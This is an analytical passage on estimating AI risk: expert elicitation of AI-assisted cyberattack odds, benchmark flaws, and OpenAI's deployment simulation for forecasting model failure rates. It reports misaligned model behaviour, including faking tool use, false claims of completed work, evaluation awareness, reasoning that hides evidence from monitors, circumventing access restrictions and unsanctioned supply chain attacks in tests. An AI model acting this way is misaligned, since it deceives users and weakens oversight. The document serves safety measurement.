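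The last column uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The two curves have similar shapes in the middle and pass through the same two points, but their task lengths differ by a factor of 2.5 at 99% success and nearly nine at 99.9%. An error in the 80% horizon has a comparable effect. At 99%, the logistic curve would give nearly 10 minutes if that horizon were four hours, and about 2 minutes if it were two and a half hours.

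Both curves also assume that failures disappear as tasks become short enough. If a model misreads 2% of instructions regardless of task length, it never reaches 99% reliability. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 short tasks without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability.

### Expert estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

For misuse, the event to predict is a successful attack by someone using the model, so a higher benchmark score implies a higher risk. The research organisation SaferAI has asked experts to convert scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks into probabilities of such an attack. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report security flaws.

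The work began with a two-hour online pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Experts considered the step of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group develops and installs malware. The organisers told them that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each of five Cybench puzzles, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve.

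Seven experts answered every question, but the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were asked. The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models available at the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. For the second-hardest of the five puzzles, the remaining experts in one discussion group gave 55% to 60%, while both in the other gave 33%.

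Both groups had the same information about what the AI model could do, so more testing on Cybench would not have settled the disagreement. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that Cybench's puzzles are tidy, isolated problems and that real malware has to work in much messier conditions. If a similar gap had appeared at each of four steps, the two groups' estimates for the whole attack would have differed about tenfold.

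Discussion within a group may also have made its members look more certain than they were. One expert gave 75% for the easiest puzzle and changed it to 30% after seeing the others' answers. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the full method, which extends this to every part of an attack. It defines "can solve", which the pilot had left undefined, as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. To check the figures for attacks without AI, the researchers sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three false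 figures.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Their simulation works as follows:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It draws a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers.
3. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
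4. It repeats this many times to build up a distribution of expected yearly losses.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up. If AI raised each of the four by 30%, expected losses would nearly triple.

Human experts supplied these estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had to give about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

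In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total losses calculated from the human estimates was much larger, sometimes more than ten times the increase calculated from the model's.

With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baseline estimates were often very lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the language model tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

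This can turn an increase into a decrease, as an invented example shows. For quantities, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage runs from 0 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, so its mean is about 23. If the estimate with AI runs from 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 12, the most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by nearly half, to about 12.

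Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the numbers can help to rank risks. As with the electronics handbook, a ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar for everything on the list. The language model's shortfall varied between factors, and how it varied between scenarios is unknown because humans assessed only one. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders do not respond. They could allow for safeguards by multiplying their figures by the chance that an attacker gets past them, but they left this out because people can still get round the safeguards on leading models.

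### Dependence between the steps of an attack

An attack with several steps succeeds only if every step does, so it has the same structure as an AND gate. Suppose an attack has three steps and each succeeds against half of all targets. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Now suppose each step works 90% of the time against the weaker half of targets and 10% of the time against the stronger half. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds 36.5% of the time, nearly three times as often.

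SaferAI's method partly allows for this by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. In the example, the correct answers are 50% for the first step and 82% for the second. The second is higher because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably facing a weak target. For the third step, the answer is 89% if the expert takes into account that both earlier steps succeeded, and 82% if they consider only the second. An expert who answers 50% for every step is in effect assuming that the steps are independent, even though the question asks for a conditional probability.

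The method also omits other kinds of dependence. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there will be either 100 attackers who succeed 10% of the time or 300 who succeed 30% of the time, with equal probability. If each attacker makes one attempt, multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives 40 successes, but the true average is 50. The method treats alternative routes for an attack as independent and makes no allowance for unlisted routes.

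Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these dependencies is difficult because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. Each pair needs evidence or another judgement, so a more realistic model may be more uncertain than a simple one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists dependence between steps and the lack of historical data among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk.

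One alternative is a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes copulas for workflows that include AI, such as a warehouse where robots replace human pickers. A copula leaves each step's probability unchanged, but someone still has to choose how strongly the steps depend on each other. SaferAI's researchers considered copulas and left them out for simplicity.

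If an AI system must complete three steps and each works 90% of the time, it has a 73% chance of finishing the job if the steps fail independently and a 90% chance if they always fail together. When failures tend to occur together, assuming independence therefore understates how often a chain of tasks succeeds. For layered safeguards, as for backup pumps, the same assumption overstates the protection, because only one layer has to work.

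### Likelihood bands instead of failure histories

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities are attainable. In their method, assessors assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, each about an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. They trace how a capability of the AI system could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the capability and backwards from the harm. Test results can inform the choice of band, but assessors don't have to convert a score directly into a probability.

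They argue that failure rates suit equipment that an engineer can take apart. An engineer can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Its behaviour also changes with further training, and a capable system may fail in ways nobody foresaw. The lack of separate parts matters less if the assessor treats the whole model as a single component and measures how often it fails. The other objections still apply, because a measured rate describes one version in one set of conditions.

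Bands reflect uncertainty better than single numbers, but they can hide large changes. A failure rate can rise from 0.002 to 0.009 and stay in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so a safeguard that cut failures by three quarters might not change the assessment. Uncertainty also grows when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If three independent steps each have a failure rate in that band, the probability that all three fail is between one in a billion and one in a million.

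Reviewers concluded that several wide uncertainty ranges in the Reactor Safety Study were still too narrow. A range for an AI risk with no failure record depends even more on judgement.

### Errors in the benchmarks

All of these methods assume that the benchmark's scoring is correct unless someone checks it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that AI models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

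Suppose that a model fails 100 of the 500 problems, or 20%. If it failed all 82 faulty ones and the rest are sound, it has 18 real failures in 418 problems, or about 4%. If it passed the faulty ones because it remembered the expected answers, it has 100 failures in 418, or 24%, and it may also have remembered answers to some of the sound problems. Faulty tests make a model look less reliable than it is and remembered answers make it look more reliable, so the two errors can cancel, as in the electronics predictions.

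Scoring errors also limit how low a failure rate a benchmark can measure. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of a benchmark's tasks, a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time. A developer who wants to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs a benchmark with a far lower error rate, or people to check every apparent failure.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, treat a benchmark as a component that can fail. They define failure as the benchmark giving its users faulty information for a real decision. They compiled 57 ways to fail and 196 measures against them from the documentation of 26 benchmarks, and used these to build a scoring system called BenchRisk. It covers whether a benchmark is comprehensive, understandable, consistent, correct and likely to stay useful over time.

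BenchRisk gives each way a benchmark can fail an initial likelihood of 1 and a severity chosen by experts, then awards points for measures that reduce either. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can adjust a model until it does well, a failure with a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3, and earns 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure.

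All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one of the five areas. BenchRisk scores rely on judgement, however. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. An assessor can use the scores to choose between benchmarks but not to correct a failure rate, because a score isn't the probability that a benchmark will mislead someone.

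Jackson and colleagues go further and judge benchmarks insufficient for risk modelling. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be. Their workshop participants worried about benchmarks on which the best models already score near the maximum, developers who tailor models to the test, and models that can detect when they are being tested. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, including Malcolm Murray, who led its cyber studies, so they are partly criticising their own method.

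They favour tests designed for a particular risk scenario and experiments that compare people working with and without AI. The experiments would replace some of the experts' guesswork with measurement, but each covers only the AI models that exist at the time. Such experiments may also become the only way to estimate what AI adds to attacks, because records of attacks without AI are becoming scarce as more attackers use it.

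*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes checking a risk model's final figures against yearly loss estimates. If the model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold, but estimates made the same way each year hardly change, something in the model is probably wrong. This test would currently be weak for cyberattacks because estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, according to Jackson and colleagues.

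## Predicting a language model's failures from its predecessor's conversations

Benchmark results need reweighting because test tasks differ from the tasks that users bring. A developer whose earlier model is already in use can avoid that step by testing the new model on real conversations with the earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI used this method, called deployment simulation, for the models behind ChatGPT. The paper reports the method's forecasts alongside what happened after release, and compares them with those of a much simpler method, the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that a new model will fail exactly as often as its predecessor.

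### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and deletes everything that follows.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another language model, the grader, marks whether the reply contains a particular kind of failure. The share of replies that do is the forecast.
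4. The researchers freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Only the conversations, which serve as the operational profile, come from the old model; the failures are the new model's own. This method relies less on the earlier system than the nuclear tables did, but it still assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, so the method cannot show how the conversation would have gone with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in a row and found no meaningful improvement.

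The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates describe only part of the models' use.

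For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims about completed work. They filed their forecasts and statistical tests on a public registry on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

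### The test against the previous rate

The table gives the revised forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies. It starts with the failures whose rates rose or fell most between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 rate (baseline) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
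| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Baseline |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Baseline |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
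| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | Baseline |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Baseline |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Baseline |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Baseline |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Simulation |
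| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Baseline |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Baseline |
| False claims of completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Baseline |

The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. The registered test used a score that measures how surprising the outcome was under each forecast. If K of N replies contain the failure and the forecast probability is p, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than the baseline's. The researchers then recalculated the average difference for every possible combination of signs on the 20 category differences, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did (a p-value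 of 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that the simulation was more accurate.

The result was not very stable:

| Forecasts | Simulation scored better | p |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Filed on 20 April, as registered | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Same forecasts, after correcting the inputs | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The important correction fixed a copying error. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was.

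The score also gives most weight to common failures. Without the category for fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. Without the category for lying about tools, the simulation's deficit would have been two and a half times as large. The study did not establish a difference between the simulation and the baseline, but a test that depends so much on two categories cannot show that they are equally good.

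The simulation does only slightly better than the baseline on other summary figures when both are calculated for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the median error calculated from the table is a factor of about 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the baseline. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale across the three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline. Both correlations are high mainly because some failures are about a hundred times as common as others.

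### Why the simulation did better where rates had changed

The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, while the simulation had a fixed bias. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is an almost exact prediction, and even a small bias is enough to make the simulation less accurate.

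The split between changed and unchanged categories also favours the simulation, because the baseline's error is the size of the change. Choosing categories that changed at least 1.5-fold therefore means choosing those where the baseline was wrong by at least that factor. A developer cannot identify these categories before release.

A developer can see beforehand where the simulation disagrees with the old rate. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the new model's actual rate in only four of them. It correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But it forecast a clear fall in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, all of which rose, so a developer who trusted it would have worried less about failures that were becoming more common.

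In OpenAI's headline result, which covers disallowed content across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models fail, were correct in seven. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed the tests, so the prediction was no change. The previous-rate baseline cannot get any of these cases right because it never predicts a change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these results as 92% and 54% without mentioning that baseline.

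For these direction forecasts, the researchers compared the simulated rates of the new and old models, which should cancel any bias that affects both. The developer could use the same idea to improve the forecast rates, by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, it changes the forecast from 12 to 8, which is further from the observed 11.4. Across the nine content categories with published figures, the correction would have reduced the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

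In the table, rates typically changed about twofold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. By the reasoning used for releases of driving software, this suggests that once the new model is in use, the old model's record should count for only one or two failures, however many conversations it covers. After GPT-5.4 had produced ten failures of one kind, its own record would have outweighed GPT-5.2's.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

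The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain the difference, because at the observed rate 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 examples rather than about three.

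To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, using conversations between people and GPT-5.4 itself. A model might fail 10 times per 100,000 replies in simulation on its predecessor's conversations, 12 times in simulation on its own conversations, and 30 times in real use. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the difference between simulation and real use for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to give the threefold error. The two effects can also work in opposite directions and partly cancel.

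The largest errors came mostly from the simulation's lack of realism. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users. They say they have since fixed this, but the study includes no later blind forecast for ChatGPT that tests the fix.

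The old conversations substituted fairly well for the new ones here, but the four models came out within about seven months and did much the same job. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a sudden change in a model's abilities. Failure rates also changed from week to week while a single model was in use, and for the typical category these changes were larger than those between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this. A forecast or baseline may therefore do better with only the most recent weeks of data.

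Tools make realism harder to achieve. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and letting an untested model do so on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. When the simulator had little information to work from, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

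### What the grader counts

The study compares failures the grader flagged in simulation with those it flagged in real use. If the grader makes the same mistakes in both, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are wrong. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier work, but even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to both rates, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm or for reinforcing delusions.

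The grader can count only the failures on its list, so the researchers also ran an automated search for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intended. The search would have found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 replies before that model's release. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies should contain about 20 examples, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is the search's detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

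### Evaluation awareness

Language models sometimes behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the difference, or its reasoning about it, evaluation awareness. Real conversations should cause less of it than invented ones, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
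| A second copy of the model classifies the exchange as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The second copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

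The match was worse in a later simulation of coding tasks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, the reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so OpenAI gives more weight to a judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, still fairly close to guessing. But Astra's reasoning is more direct evidence of what may have influenced it, because the judge's results show only whether another model can spot the simulation.

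The grader reads the chain of thought to identify deception and other misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A fall in flagged failures could therefore mean that the model failed less often, that its reasoning revealed less, or both. Tomek Korbak, a researcher on the deployment simulation study, told the news site Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in what monitors can learn from a chain of thought.

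### Forecasts from public conversations

All published comparisons of forecasts with outcomes come from OpenAI, which developed the method, graded its own models and used its own private data. It reported unfavorable results, including the failed overall test, but outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison without the conversations.

The public dataset WildChat is a partial alternative to recent private conversations. It contains a million conversations that volunteers held with older OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of them. The resulting predictions of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared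 with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a new model fails twice as often as the old one.

The forecasts were worst for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the figure of 37 probably comes from a different kind of average, one more affected by a few extreme misses. The forecasts were worse for agentic failures because the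 WildChat sample consisted largely of short conversations. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because it is hard to tell that a model has hidden a doubt without seeing the doubt.

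Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Nobody compared the results with other companies' real conversations, so this agreement does not show that WildChat can predict failure rates for those companies' models. Both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour that Petri was meant to find. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge may have favoured other OpenAI models.

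### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. Forecasts of slightly higher rates are also imprecise. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, corresponds to about two flagged replies, and two flags are compatible with any rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. Much of that forecast's error could therefore be due to chance.

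If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Yet a service that handles a billion conversations a year would have about 100 such failures. Under the 3/n bound, ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million replies without a failure.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky and that the model fails on one in 100,000 of them and one in a billion of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 10 million. A million replies in risky conversations would contain about ten failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of the same size. However, it is difficult to know which conversations are risky. Even if a million conversations thought to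 be ordinary contained no failures, the failure rate among such conversations could still be 3 in a million, 30 times the overall rate estimated above.

Another approach forecasts behaviour that has not yet appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the chance that each prompt will lead to a harmful reply, even when such a reply is too rare to show up in a few attempts. They can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write. They found that the highest chance of a harmful reply among a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets larger, and used this to forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

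Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of a harmful reply, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If this pattern continues and future prompts resemble those in the test, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The evaluator must specify the harmful reply in advance, so this method cannot reveal unknown failures.

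### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for later models. In simulations of the company's internal coding work, GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Separate tests for the GPT-5.6 system card found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, although a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected it to do worse. The grader flagged serious misaligned behaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the 53% reduction has a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

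Other tests of the same two models give very different ratios, and in one of them the rate rose:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misaligned behaviour in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace software, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
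| Attacks on a planted target outside a difficult hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed supply chain attacks outside a hacking test's scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The last row comes from a simulated test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, so the previous-rate baseline would have forecast zero for Sol. It would have forecast 6.3% for Astra, less than a quarter of the observed rate.

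These percentages do not measure how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI built the test to resemble earlier incidents, and Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the environment was simulated. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and two in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, and the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

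A random sample of coding tasks would rarely contain the situation AISI tested, in which a model has already failed at a hard hacking problem and finds internet access apparently left open. The fall in serious flags and the rise in supply chain attacks can therefore both be real. To predict the attacks, a developer needs to know how often the situation will arise in use and how often the model attacks when it does. The predecessor's conversations can help estimate how often the situation will arise, but Sol's attack rate was a poor guide to how often the model attacks.

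Some failures also require abilities that the predecessor lacked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which models had to break into a well-protected simulated company network. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The attack was an assigned task rather than misbehaviour, but Sol's record, however long, could not have included an attack that Sol was unable to carry out. AISI considers past incidents valuable for testing new models, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question".
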